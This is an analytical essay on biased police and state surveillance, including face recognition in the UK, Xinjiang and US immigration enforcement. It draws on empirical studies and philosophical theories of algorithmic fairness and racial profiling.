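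Winson reports in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* that by August 2026 the regulator had audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. Six years after the Bridges ruling, the regulator still found compliance inconsistent and listed checks on accuracy and bias among the areas that needed improvement.

One reason may be the lack of a common standard. Jennings writes that until very recently there was no nationally approved or mandatory test, so each force had to ask its supplier for evidence. The Home Office plans a law that would set specific obligations for police and other public bodies that use face recognition, and the new watchdog would take over existing oversight roles. The government also intends to make the rules for police and private companies more consistent.

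The European Union has stricter rules on when police may scan crowds. Gikay (2025) notes that its AI Act allows live face recognition in cases of serious crime, such as terrorism. The act also allows it for a few other purposes, including searches for missing people. Police need a national law that permits its use, approval from a court or independent authority, and an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. Gikay expects difficulties in putting the act into practice because accuracy and the legal limits have not been tested enough.

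The AI Act also requires developers of high-risk systems, including many used by police and welfare offices, to examine their data for bias and, where appropriate, report how well the system works for particular groups. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Neither the AI Act nor the Equality Act sets a maximum disparity, so regulators and courts would still have to decide whether a gap like the one in Chelmsford is too large.

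## What does heavier surveillance do to the people watched?

Surveillance can change the lives of people who never face a criminal charge. Young Americans whom police have stopped but not arrested are more likely than others to go without medical care they need, and internet users read less about sensitive subjects after learning that the government was monitoring them. Almost all of the research on these effects concerns ordinary policing or internet monitoring, not AI. Cameras also modestly reduce some kinds of crime, and about two-thirds of adults in England and Wales support police use of face recognition. But when a government uses surveillance to target an ethnic group, a more accurate system does more harm.

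### Avoiding hospitals, banks and schools

*Surveillance and System Avoidance* (Brayne, 2014) tested whether Americans who have had contact with the police avoid organisations that keep formal records. The study used a national survey of 15,170 people aged 18 to 26 and did not involve AI. Police had stopped and questioned about 8% of them but never arrested them.

The table compares each group's odds with those of people who had no police contact. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An asterisk marks a difference that could easily be due to chance.

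| | Only stopped | Arrested, not convicted | Convicted, not jailed | Jailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went without needed medical care | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.33 | 1.10* |
| Had no bank account | 0.94* | 1.29 | 1.54 | 1.51 |
| Neither studying nor working | 1.20* | 1.30 | 1.30 | 2.18 |
| Did no volunteering | 0.92* | 0.93* | 0.87* | 0.73* |
| Took part in no religious group | 0.99* | 1.14* | 1.24* | 1.41* |

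If 22% of people with no police contact went without care they needed, then odds 1.33 times as high for people whom police had only stopped would mean that about 27% of them went without it. This comparison accounts for differences in health, insurance, education, drug use and self-reported offending.

Brayne argues that people avoid hospitals and banks because they fear that police could get their records. Police contact did not make people significantly less likely to volunteer or join religious groups, which suggests that they were not simply withdrawing from society. But money could explain some of this pattern, since doctors charge fees and churches don't, and the analysis did not adjust for income. Employers also turn away people with criminal records, so a convicted person without a job may not be avoiding employers.

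Among people whom police had only stopped, who had no conviction to put off an employer, only the medical result was statistically significant. Brayne also followed people over several years to see whether an arrest changed their behaviour, but the later interviews did not cover stops, so the evidence on stops comes from comparing different people at one point in time.

People may avoid an institution even if it shares no information with the police. Brayne cites research in which welfare recipients avoided banks for fear of losing their benefits, even in states that did not ask for recent bank records. Sometimes the fear is justified. In Operation Talon, American officials telephoned people with outstanding warrants, invited them to a welfare office on a pretext and arrested them there. They made more than 10,000 arrests between 1997 and 2006.

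*Race, space, and surveillance* (Remster and Kramer, 2018) used the same national survey and found that avoidance was not specific to men of colour. According to a summary by the sociology website The Society Pages, police and court contact reduced the use of medical care and banks among all racial groups, but also made some people more politically active.

Even if contact with the justice system affects everyone equally, a group with more contact suffers more harm. Suppose contact makes people five percentage points more likely to miss medical care. If 30% of one group and 10% of another have had contact, the share missing care rises by 1.5 points in the first group and 0.5 in the second. New York police made 4.4 million stops between 2004 and 2012, according to The Century Foundation, a think tank. More than 80% were of Black or Latino people, and 98.5% of searches found no weapon. In Brayne's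 sample, however, Black respondents were no more likely than white ones to report contact with the justice system, after adjustment for education, offending and other differences.

For a 2014 study, Amanda Geller and colleagues surveyed about 1,260 young men in New York. Those whom police had stopped more often reported more symptoms of anxiety and trauma. The men answered only once, so the survey could not establish whether the stops or the symptoms came first. A 2019 study by Joscha Legewie and Jeffrey Fagan had a stronger design, because the city sent extra officers into different neighbourhoods at different times. Test scores fell among Black boys after these surges, but the researchers found no clear effect on Black girls or Hispanic pupils. Neither study involved AI, though a program that decides where to send patrols could influence which children experience a surge.

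### Reading, speaking and going out

In June 2013, newspapers revealed that the US National Security Agency was monitoring internet use on a vast scale. In a 2016 paper, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney compared Wikipedia traffic before and after the news and found that views of 48 terrorism-related articles had dropped by roughly 20 to 30%, depending on the calculation. Page counts don't record who stopped reading, so the study can't show whether Muslims, for example, became more cautious than other people.

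Elizabeth Stoycheff studied speech rather than reading in an experiment with 255 participants, published in 2016. Some participants saw a reminder that the government might monitor what they did online, and all of them then said how willing they would be to respond to a Facebook post about American air strikes. The reminder made many of those who thought most others disagreed with them less willing to speak up. This effect was concentrated among people who considered government monitoring justified. Nobody arrested or questioned the participants, so the experiment isolated the effect of feeling watched, but it measured only what people said they would do.

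The same limitation applies to the best British figures on AI cameras. The Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025) surveyed 3,920 people in England and Wales and asked whether live face recognition would affect their decision to enter an area. Two-thirds said it would make no difference, 17% would consider staying away or spending less time there, 4% would avoid the area completely, and 8% would be more willing to go. People from ethnic minorities were more likely to say they might stay away.

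Many people may not act on these intentions, and some will never notice the cameras. Police could check whether people stay away by counting pedestrians on the same street with and without a camera van, but a simple count would not show whether one ethnic group was staying away more than another.

Police also use face recognition to check on people they are not looking to arrest. The Home Office reports that officers at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival in London used it to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaking court orders or the rules of the register. The police have a good reason to monitor people on the register, but the other 79 were stopped without being arrested. If police added other groups to watchlists in the same way, many more people could face repeated checks without being wanted for anything.

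### Do cameras and targeted policing reduce crime?

Ordinary CCTV has a much longer record than AI cameras. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention*, a review of 40 years of research, found a modest but statistically significant fall in crime. The effects were largest and most consistent in car parks, and schemes worked better when staff actively watched the screens than when the cameras only recorded. Security World Market's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought* reports that cameras tended to reduce property, vehicle and drug crime but not violence or disorder. Software that alerts staff to a face or an event might bring some of the benefits of active monitoring, but the review did not test that.

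The most prominent British claim in favour of AI cameras comes from Croydon in south London, where police mounted face recognition cameras on lampposts between October 2025 and March 2026. The pilot led to 173 arrests, including arrests of people wanted for rape and kidnap. Crime in the area was 10.5% lower than a year earlier, and offences linked to violence against women and girls were 21% lower.

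The arrests are a clear benefit, but it is less clear that the cameras caused the fall in crime. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* compares the six months with the same period a year earlier, which can't rule out that crime would have fallen anyway. If one arrest every 35 minutes refers to operating time, the cameras ran for only about 100 hours, or 2% of the six months. To explain the fall, they would have had to prevent crime mostly while they were off, either because the arrests removed frequent offenders or because people didn't know when the cameras were running.

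Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) reports 24 operations and notes that the force gave no evidence directly linking the fall in violence against women and girls to face recognition. The force says it scanned almost half a million people with one false alert. According to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, the force had not released its full evaluation and planned to cover the pilot in an annual report around October 2026. A better test would compare Croydon with similar town centres that had no cameras.

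*Police facial recognition applications and violent crime control in U.S. cities* covers 268 cities from 1997 to 2020. It compares how crime changed after a city adopted face recognition with changes over the same period in cities that had not yet adopted it. Adoption was followed by lower rates of homicide and other serious violence, without greater racial disparities in arrests for violent offences.

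However, Johnson, Johnson and McCurdy (2022) compared 1,136 cities in 2016 and found that face recognition was associated with more arrests of Black people, fewer arrests of white people and a wider racial gap. Both results can be right if the technology affects arrests for lesser offences differently from arrests for violence. Their methods could also explain the difference. In a single-year comparison, existing differences between cities are more likely to look like effects of the software, while in a study over many years, the effects of other improvements that police made at the same time may look like effects of the software.

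Targeted policing can also reduce violence with few extra arrests, as Pittsburgh's hot-spot patrols did. A strategy in Baltimore focused enforcement, social services and community outreach on gun violence. *Reducing Gun Violence at Scale* finds that violence fell while total arrests stayed flat, with many more arrests for serious violent crimes but fewer for other offenses. The strategy was not an AI system, but its results suggest that police can make a city safer without watching or arresting more people.

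### Who supports police face recognition?

In the Home Office survey, 64% of people supported police use of face recognition and 11% opposed it. White people and those over 55 were more likely to support it, while Black people, people under 35 and graduates were more likely to oppose it. Support was 81% among people who trusted the police completely and 30% among those who did not trust them at all. Even in that last group, only 39% were opposed, and about 31% took neither side.

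More people worry about police face recognition than oppose it. NatCen's *How does the public feel about artificial intelligence (AI)*, based on a British survey from 2024–25, found that this use of AI worried 57% of Black people and 52% of Asian people, compared with 39% of the general public.

How many people say they worry about bias depends on the question. In the Home Office survey, 20% of people chose bias from a list of possible concerns, while 68% chose misuse or hacking. But in a 2025 survey for the ICO, 49% thought the technology might work less well for some groups. Many people may therefore expect unequal accuracy without considering it a reason to worry about police use.

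More recent surveys suggest that people accept the technology more readily than they trust its operators. In a January 2026 survey of 1,001 people in England and Wales, reported on the University of Reading's research blog, almost 80% were comfortable with police using face recognition to look for people on a watchlist. That was about the same as in a 2020 survey of the whole UK, but the share who trusted police to use it responsibly had fallen from 63% to about 55%. The Police Foundation's *Focus groups on policing and technology* (2026) describes similar attitudes among 36 Londoners, most of whom wanted police to use more technology if it was effective, proportionate and accountable.

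In the Home Office survey, 79% of respondents said live scanning was always or usually acceptable in a high-crime area, compared with 36% for a low-crime area. This supports the police practice of sending vans to hotspots, but the people who approve of scanning high-crime areas don't necessarily live in one. A survey of residents in the most-scanned neighbourhoods, such as central Croydon, would better show whether the people most affected think the scanning is worthwhile.

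### Surveillance aimed at an ethnic group

In the cases so far, officials wanted to find offenders or people in need of help, and unequal treatment was usually a side effect. In Xinjiang, the region of western China where most Uyghurs live, the authorities have used surveillance to control a mostly Muslim population.

Police there use a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the platform's police app and published an analysis in 2019. The app directed officers to investigate people for lawful behaviour, such as rarely using the front door, collecting money for a mosque or using an unusual amount of electricity. Many of its checks were simple rules that officials had written, such as one to investigate anyone driving a car registered to another person. Because such rules aren't trained on data, they don't inherit bias from it.

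In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, according to a leaked official bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them, or 64%, to what they called "education and training", and placed another 706 in criminal detention. The UN human rights office concluded in 2022 that China's detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims may amount to crimes against humanity. China rejects that conclusion and describes its policies as counter-terrorism and vocational training.

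Other Chinese software used a person's appearance to guess whether they were Uyghur. The New York Times reported in 2019 that police in Sanmenxia, a city far from Xinjiang, had run such checks 500,000 times in a month. In 2020, the research firm IPVM and the Washington Post revealed a document showing that the technology company Huawei had tested a "Uyghur alarm" in Megvii's face recognition software. Huawei said this was only a test, and Megvii said it did not design its products to target ethnic groups.

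A more accurate version of this software would make the problem worse. Suppose a city has a million residents, of whom 10,000 are Uyghur:

| | Uyghurs flagged | Other people flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 90% of Uyghurs, wrongly flags 1% of others | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Makes no mistakes | 10,000 | 0 |

The improved software no longer mistakes 9,900 people for Uyghurs, but police now use it to find every Uyghur in the city. An auditor who checked only for errors would give it a perfect score.

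Better data can help when a system fails to do what its operators want. If a welfare office wants to find fraud but its records mostly show which neighbourhoods investigators visited, random checks would give it a better label. The Uyghur detector's label is ethnicity, which is what its operators want it to predict, so the remedy has to change what officials may use surveillance for. The law the Home Office proposed in November 2026 would do some of this in Britain by allowing police to use face recognition only where they believe wanted people could be present.

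The difference is less clear when a government says it aims to prevent crime. Officials in Xinjiang could describe their platform as a crime prediction system with poor inputs, and someone who believed them might recommend better data on terrorism. How operators respond when they learn of a disparity is some evidence of their purpose. Amsterdam abandoned its welfare model because the bias conflicted with the city's aims. The operators of an alarm that reacts only to Uyghurs have no such reason to abandon it, because it is meant to single out Uyghurs.

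### Face scanning by US immigration agents

Mobile Fortify, a phone app that American immigration agents use, falls between these two kinds of bias. It lets an agent photograph someone in the street and search several government databases for their face. Its official purpose is to establish identity and immigration status, not ethnicity. According to a government document that reporters obtained in 2025, people could not refuse a scan, and officials would keep the photographs for 15 years, even those of US citizens.

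*Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes how agents used the app in Minnesota in early 2026 during Operation Metro Surge. Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, who campaign for migrants' rights, argue that agents chose people by race and went to places where they assumed immigrants would be. Agents can't tell a person's immigration status by looking, so they also scanned citizens. Gurmu and colleagues add that face recognition is less accurate for darker-skinned people. They rely partly on *Gender Shades*, which did not test face matching, but newer tests of face matching have also found racial gaps.

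Greater accuracy would solve only part of this problem. Suppose agents pick out 1,000 people who look foreign to them, and 900 are citizens. A perfect app would clear all 900, but only after agents had stopped and photographed them.

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) is also expanding its surveillance. It plans to give potentially more than 1,000 agencies an app that checks immigration status by face (Cox, 2026, *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces*). Some local police already have access to one (Anderson, 2026, *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*). ICE is also connecting its separate enforcement databases and has 12 AI applications in use (Kimery, 2026, *ICE builds common data and AI layer as biometric enforcement expands*). If Brayne is right about why people avoid institutions that keep records, wider data sharing could keep more immigrants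 away from them, including those in the country legally.

It is hard to know how much of the harm in Minnesota came from the app. Gurmu and colleagues cite the city of Minneapolis's estimates of 4,000 arrests and a $700 million impact on residents, businesses and the city government, and a Human Rights Watch report that people sheltered at home for weeks because agents used force unpredictably. Thousands of armed agents would probably have frightened people even without face recognition. The app may have made the campaign worse by letting agents check more people in a day, but we can't tell how much worse from the operation's total cost. The same difficulty arises in Xinjiang, where the database operated alongside checkpoints and mass detention.

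The spread of face scanning to local police could provide better evidence. If agencies get the app at different times, researchers could compare clinic visits and school attendance before and after each starts using it, as Legewie and Fagan did with police surges in New York. If agencies also began making more immigration arrests when they got the app, the comparison would mislead unless it included places where police increased those arrests without the app.

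## Is biased surveillance a wrong of its own kind?

Biased surveillance is a distinct wrong in a limited sense, because it leaves some people more likely than others to be punished for the same behaviour, even if the system makes no mistakes and officials treat everyone it catches alike. Existing moral principles are enough to condemn this, and a bank can commit the same wrong. But the usual remedy for a biased decision is to make the system work better for the group it treats badly, and doing this with a surveillance system can make the problem worse.

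### Two comparisons

Anyone who calls biased surveillance a wrong of its own kind is distinguishing it both from equal surveillance and from biased decisions about loans or jobs. If police scanned every street in a city equally often, residents might object to the loss of privacy, but nobody could complain that police had singled them out. The claim also implies that a man whom police watch because of his race has a complaint that a man denied a loan because of his race does not.

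Whether biased surveillance is a wrong of its own kind affects what can justify it. *Racial Profiling* (Risse and Zeckhauser 2004), a philosophical defence of some police use of race, argues that a government that fails to prevent an attack has not violated the victim's right not to be attacked, but a government that discriminates against people does something close to attacking them itself. If profiling is discrimination of this kind, a reduction in crime can't justify it, just as scientists may not kill someone with an unusual genetic makeup to find a cure for cancer. If profiling is an ordinary harm, as Risse and Zeckhauser think it usually is, officials can weigh it against the crimes it prevents.

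### How watching differs from deciding

A biased lender harms people when it turns them down. It is less clear that a camera van harms people just by scanning everyone who walks past, nearly all of them innocent, before anyone has made a decision about them. Königs (2022), in *Government Surveillance, Privacy, and Legitimacy*, imagines a state that records its citizens on a vast scale, with perfect safeguards ensuring that officials never look at the data improperly and use it only to enforce laws justly. Königs feels uneasy about such a state but thinks it would be irrational to object, because the harm of surveillance comes from access to the data and its misuse, not from collection alone.

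People whom the state watches more than others have little reason to be reassured by that argument. A state that recorded only some of its citizens would struggle to enforce its laws justly, because it would prosecute a thief on a street with cameras but miss one on the next street. Königs also worries that democracies use surveillance to enforce laws that carry excessive punishments. If a drug law is too harsh, the people under the heaviest surveillance will suffer most from it. Some people also change their behaviour because they expect officials to check on them. Americans who avoid hospitals after a police stop may be doing this.

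People can rarely refuse surveillance. Someone who distrusts one bank can apply to another, but US immigration agents do not let people decline a face scan. The difference is limited, though, because few people can manage without a job or credit, and a shopper can sometimes walk around a camera van. Lack of consent also doesn't make a burden wrong by itself, since governments collect taxes and conscript soldiers without it.

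The use of force separates police from banks more than it separates biased surveillance from biased decisions. An officer who acts on an alert can stop, search and handcuff someone, while a bank can only refuse to lend. But a judge who denies bail because of a biased risk score also relies on force, and a shop that follows its Black customers around may never touch them.

Surveillance can also produce the evidence that seems to justify it, as in the feedback loops of crime prediction. Lending has similar loops, because a bank never learns whether the people it rejects would have repaid, and rejection may push them towards expensive loans that damage their credit. If so, they really do become riskier borrowers, whereas heavier policing can make people look more criminal without any change in their behaviour. But a manager who underrates women's work creates equally misleading records, so this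 problem isn't unique to surveillance.

Heavier surveillance also marks a group as suspect. A biased hiring program implies that people in a group are less capable, while targeted policing implies that they are dangerous, which can be more humiliating. How much that message hurts depends on history. Risse and Zeckhauser point out that hardly anyone minds when police screen men aged 15 to 40 more than elderly women. Hosein (2018) argues that profiling African Americans or Muslims is wrong even if it reduces crime, while profiling white men may be permissible. But history also affects how much a message about ability hurts, so this argument supports only a difference of degree between biased surveillance and other kinds of bias.

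The strongest reason to consider biased surveillance a distinct wrong is that it subjects people to arbitrary power. Philosophers in the republican tradition hold that people are unfree if someone can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. Risse and Zeckhauser describe a 1996 case in which a police officer stopped Alvin Penn, the African American deputy president of the Connecticut State Senate, in a town that was 98% white. The officer asked whether Penn knew which town he was in. When Penn asked why that mattered, the officer said he did not have to give a reason and would cite Penn for speeding if Penn made an issue of it.

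The threat was credible because most drivers eventually break some traffic rule. If police watch someone closely enough, they will probably find a reason to act, and they can then choose whether to use it. A bank has no such power over people who have never applied to it, but employers and tax offices can have it if they keep detailed records of what people do.

### When accuracy is the burden

In most services, a group suffers when the system works badly for it. If a medical scanner misses tumours in Black patients, a more accurate scanner will help them. More accurate surveillance can harm a group, because the people it is used to find usually don't want to be found. A higher true positive rate for one group means more of its offenders face punishment while equally guilty people in other groups escape. This is one reason it mattered that Essex's cameras appeared to recognise Black people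 on the watchlist more often than others on it.

Risse and Zeckhauser give an example that involves no mistakes at all. Police stop 40% of Black drivers who exceed a speed limit by ten miles an hour but only 20% of white drivers who do the same. Suppose 1,000 drivers from each group are speeding:

| | Black drivers | White drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stopped while speeding | 400 | 200 |
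| Stopped while driving legally | 0 | 0 |

All 600 stops are correct, so the false positive rate is zero for both groups. An audit that looked only for wrongful stops would find none, even though Black drivers would receive twice as many fines for the same driving.

A correct stop can also lead to treatment that has nothing to do with the offence. In 1992, Maryland police stopped Robert Wilkins, a public defender, and his relatives for driving 60 miles an hour in a 55 zone on their way home from a funeral. Officers made the family stand in the rain while they searched the car with drug-sniffing dogs and found nothing.

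A speeding driver can't complain about the fine itself, but can complain that police enforce the rule against one group and let another ignore it. This complaint is a response to the argument that catching more guilty people wrongs nobody because they have no right to escape. Even Risse and Zeckhauser accept a version of it. In their view, a police force that profiles when the likely offenders are minorities must also profile when they are white.

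Accurate surveillance can also protect the group it targets. If burglars mostly steal from people of their own race, a system that is better at finding burglars in one group will protect more of that group's homes. Cannabis possession has no obvious victim, so finding more users in one group mainly burdens that group. Whether greater accuracy helps or harms a group therefore depends partly on the offence.

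This reversal also occurs outside policing. If a lender is better at spotting future defaulters in one group than in others, it will refuse more of that group's bad risks and lend to more of the bad risks elsewhere. But it will probably also be better at recognising that group's good risks, who will get loans. A successful applicant ends up better off than if the lender had never assessed them. By contrast, the best result most innocent people can hope for from a face scan or a search is that police leave them alone, as they would have without it. Missing people are the main exception. Everyone benefits from any reduction in crime, including people whom no camera watches.

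Equal accuracy would not solve the problem either. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Zhang (2022) argues that equal accuracy in pretrial risk scores is hard to measure and would not ensure equal justice. Zhang instead proposes a standard of relational equality, the idea that people should be able to deal with one another, and with the state, as equals. By that standard, the speeding stops are unfair because police intervene over one group's minor offences but tolerate the other's.

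### Compounding an earlier injustice

Three recent theories try to explain why even accurate predictions can be unfair. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that people have a moral reason not to compound injustices that others have committed. Someone compounds an injustice if they act on it or its direct effects and so make its victim worse off. Her main example is Amy, whose partner has abused her. As a victim of abuse, Amy is more likely than average to die in the coming year, so an insurer that sets accurate prices will charge her more for life insurance. In Hellman's view, the higher price compounds the injustice even though the insurer did not commit the abuse.

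Past injustice can make data inaccurate, as when unequal policing distorts arrest records, and better data would correct this. But injustice can also change the facts that the data record. If segregation and poor schools have raised crime in a neighbourhood, an accurate forecast will still lead police to send more officers there. Hellman (2023) stresses that more accurate data will not fix this second kind of unfairness.

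In Hellman's account, other reasons can outweigh the duty not to compound injustice. A person may leave a violent partner, for example, even if the partner is violent because of childhood abuse. A police force could accept that its patrols compound an injustice and still send them to prevent shootings.

One difficulty is that the problem may not be injustice. Suppose a parole board counts it against a prisoner that his father and brother are also in prison. This may seem unfair even if the family's history was bad luck and nobody wronged them. Hellman accepts that there may also be a reason not to compound misfortune. In *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World*, Lippert-Rasmussen examines the complaint that scores such as COMPAS compound injustice. He argues that some of its appeal comes from a separate duty of proportionality, so people who find the complaint convincing may be reacting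 to that duty instead. In *Is there a duty not to compound injustice?*, he also finds problems with how Hellman words that duty and suggests amendments.

Even if the duty holds despite these objections, it does not make biased surveillance a distinct kind of wrong. Hellman's own examples are mostly about insurance, jobs and loans. If biased surveillance is wrong because it compounds injustice, it is wrong for the same reason as a biased lending decision.

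### Predictions that work worse for disadvantaged groups

Lazar and Stone argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) that a prediction can be unjust regardless of how anyone uses it. They hold that a model is just only if nobody could improve its performance for disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate loss for advantaged ones. Suppose a face-matching program wrongly matches 10 in 1,000 people from a disadvantaged group and 1 in 1,000 from an advantaged group. If retraining could reduce the first rate to 4 in 1,000 while raising the second to 2 in 1,000, the original program would probably fail their test.

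Their theory explains why unequal errors can be worse in state surveillance than elsewhere. They argue that a model is more unjust if a powerful organisation endorses it or if the reason for its poor performance is objectionable. One example is exam-monitoring software that works worse on darker skin, partly because cameras are designed with lighter skin as the norm.

Lazar and Stone also answer Hedden, who used predictions about coins to argue that fairness does not require equal error rates. They agree that the coin predictions are not unjust, because nothing is at stake and no group in the example has suffered injustice. But they argue that unequal error rates start to look unfair once the predictions repeatedly bring people benefits and burdens, and more so in an unjust society.

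The theory works less well when accurate identification is itself a burden. Better "performance" can mean a lower false positive rate, which helps a disadvantaged group, or a higher true positive rate, which can mean more arrests. Software that recognised every Uyghur without error would pass the theory's test. Lazar and Stone could still condemn it, because they think just outcomes and procedures matter more than just predictions, but they would then be objecting to what the authorities do with the software.

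### Evidence that depends on past injustice

*Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) compares two systems that send police to the same places. One forecasts crime from historical records. The other uses cameras spread evenly across a city. When someone reports a violent crime, it searches nearby footage for suspects and directs officers to the area. If crime is more common in minority neighbourhoods, both systems will send more police there, and innocent residents will face more needless stops and mistaken arrests. The forecasting system still seems less fair than the camera system.

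Loi and colleagues argue that existing theories can't explain why the forecasting system seems less fair than the other one. Even if a city gave both systems the same false positive rate by requiring stronger evidence before acting on a forecast, the forecasts would still seem less fair. Hellman's principle counts against both systems, because both respond to crime that past injustice helped to cause. Lazar and Stone take background injustice into account, but it is the same for both systems. Prediction isn't the problem either, since it is reasonable for police to expect trouble at a large event.

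One proposed test is whether the evidence would still be informative if the relevant injustice had never happened. The first step is to work out why the evidence is informative and whether that reason involves an injustice. If it does, the next step is to imagine a similar world without the injustice and judge whether the evidence would still help. In American cities, for example, discriminatory lending known as redlining contributed to segregation, which led to underfunded schools, unemployment and concentrated poverty. Without that history, past crime in those neighbourhoods would probably be little help in predicting future crime, but camera footage of a robbery would still be evidence of the robbery.

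| Evidence | Why it is informative | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Past crime in a segregated neighbourhood | Segregation led to poverty and crime | Fails |
| Past thefts at a busy station | Crowds make theft easier | Passes |
| A series of break-ins on one block | Burglars return to the same places | Passes |
| Postcode as a guide to credit risk | Segregation limited access to wealth | Fails |
| Video of a robbery | The camera recorded the event | Passes |

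Some programs rely on both kinds of evidence. Loi and colleagues list PredPol among those that depend on structural injustice, but its formula adds a short-lived aftershock to a background rate. If segregation explains the background rate, that part of the forecast fails the test, but the aftershock passes because it comes from burglars' tendency to return. A department could send patrols only in response to aftershocks, but it would then ignore places where the risk is always high.

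Loi and colleagues argue that reasonable confidence about what a just society would look like is enough, even though a critic could object that nobody knows. For instance, eyewitnesses would almost certainly still report crimes in a just society. Past arrests are harder to classify because they predict future offending for several reasons, including police discrimination, lasting poverty and perhaps a person's own habits. Loi and colleagues think arrests could lose their predictive value in a just society, but they do not claim to know.

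Police may still use evidence that fails the test. Loi and colleagues recommend more caution before using such evidence to punish people, but they see the failure as an extra reason to use it for support, such as better street lighting or mediation of local disputes. They accept that a police patrol can count as support if officers act as helpful neighbours. This leaves much of the dispute over hotspot policing unresolved, because supporters and critics disagree about whether the patrols protect or control residents.

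The test also misses the simplest case of biased surveillance. Suppose the city removes the cameras from white neighbourhoods and leaves the others in place. The remaining footage is as informative as before, and would be equally informative in a just society, so it passes the test. But robbers in white neighbourhoods are now more likely to escape. Loi and colleagues assume that cameras are placed evenly because they agree that uneven placement would raise concerns about fairness. Their theory covers problems with the evidence itself, so it doesn't explain what is wrong with collecting evidence from only some people.

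They also apply the test to health care. A clinic might deny a drug to patients with unstable housing because those patients are more likely to miss appointments. In a just society, housing would not predict how well the treatment worked, so the evidence fails the test. As with the other two theories, the fault they identify is one that surveillance shares with ordinary decisions.

### The case that profiling adds little harm

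Risse and Zeckhauser argue that most of the harm people blame on profiling comes from racism elsewhere in society. They assume that members of some racial groups commit certain crimes more often, and that stopping members of those groups more often reduces crime more than any other measure with the same cost and disruption. They condemn police abuse and any use of race beyond what helps reduce crime.

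The law professor Randall Kennedy argued that resentment and lost trust make profiling too harmful to justify. Risse and Zeckhauser reply by imagining two societies. In an America without racism, they think, police could use race in investigations without causing offence. In today's America with profiling banned and nothing else changed, Black people would be only slightly better off. They call the harm of profiling largely expressive, meaning that it occurs mainly because of the harm that other practices do. A neo-Nazi march through a neighbourhood where Holocaust survivors live, for example, does expressive harm even if the marchers only march. They conclude that anyone weighing the harms of profiling against its benefits should count only the harm that profiling adds, which the reduction in crime may outweigh.

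Risse and Zeckhauser admit that they can't prove the added harm is small. Their way of counting can also hide harm. Suppose ten practices, from school funding to police stops, all treat a group as inferior, and together they do 100 units of harm. If a government ends any one of them, the other nine still treat the group as inferior, so the harm falls by only one unit. Judged separately, the ten practices appear to do ten units of harm, which leaves out the other 90. Risse and Zeckhauser suggest that the harms of profiling and racism may overlap in this way. They deny that their argument could excuse any racist practice, because profiling, unlike most of the others, can reduce crime.

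Their stronger argument is that profiling can benefit the group it targets. Most crimes by Black Americans have Black victims, and police have often ignored those crimes out of racism. This neglect may continue today, and may be one reason Fogliato and colleagues found lower arrest rates for violence by Black offenders.

Risse and Zeckhauser use a simple game to show how policing might help young people stay out of gangs. The numbers are invented and show how well off a teenager would be:

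| Policing | Teenager's choice | If friends obey the law | If friends join a gang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective | Obey the law | 10 | 4 |
| Ineffective | Join a gang | 6 | 8 |
| Effective | Obey the law | 10 | 4 |
| Effective | Join a gang | 1 | 2 |

If policing is ineffective, a teenager whose friends have joined a gang is better off joining too, even though all of them would be better off if nobody joined. Effective policing makes obeying the law the better choice whatever the friends do, so parents might accept more frequent police stops if the stops kept their children out of gangs.

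This doesn't justify every stop. State troopers in New Jersey stopped Elmo Randolph, a Black dentist, more than 50 times between 1991 and 2000 and, he said, never gave him a ticket. Risse and Zeckhauser accept that he probably gained nothing from the stops, and they would allow such a burden only if the need to fight crime were urgent. They also can't see how extra airport screening would particularly benefit Arabs. They refuse to impose profiling on a community for its own good and say the community would have to approve it democratically. Another way to share the burden would be to compensate everyone police stop but do not arrest.

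Even if the argument succeeds, it does not defend the kinds of bias described in earlier sections. It assumes that the stops are the best way to reduce crime, which is probably false if they are based on arrest records that exaggerate one group's offending. Risse and Zeckhauser also count a practice as discrimination if it helps to keep a group oppressed, whatever its purpose. Legewie and Fagan found that Black boys' test scores fell after police surges in New York. If heavier policing holds back Black children's education, it arguably meets that definition, and by Risse and Zeckhauser's reasoning, a reduction in crime would not excuse it.

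### Would watching everyone equally solve the problem?

According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the philosopher Annabelle Lever replied to Risse and Zeckhauser that if a search is as small a burden as supporters of profiling suggest, police could search people at random, and innocent white people should accept this as readily as innocent Black people. Lever also suggests that if racism causes much of the crime, the people who benefit from racism should bear the burden of fighting it. Risse and Zeckhauser had already rejected searching everyone, arguing that it would cost more for the same security and that governments would do more good by spending the extra money on ending racism.

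In *The Relative Moral Risks of Untargeted and Targeted Surveillance*, Hadjimatheou defends watching everyone in some settings. People feel stigma when they are singled out, and an airport that scans every passenger marks nobody as a suspect. Profiling carries the highest risk of discrimination because it relies on broad generalisations about groups. The risk is lower if officers must search everyone or can act only on strong evidence about a particular person. British counter-terrorism police once had a power to stop and search people on little more than a hunch, and in 2008–09 as few as 0.6% of those searches led to an arrest. Hadjimatheou thinks officers would have discriminated less under either stricter rule.

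Watching everyone takes privacy away from far more innocent people than targeted surveillance does. Hadjimatheou thinks this can be justified where everyone takes part in the same activity and the rules are clear, as with airport scanners or speed cameras. An airport scanner that finds few weapons may be working well, because people know about it and leave their weapons at home. But people can break the criminal law anywhere, including at home, so watching everyone closely enough to enforce all of it would require something like the surveillance in George Orwell's *1984*.

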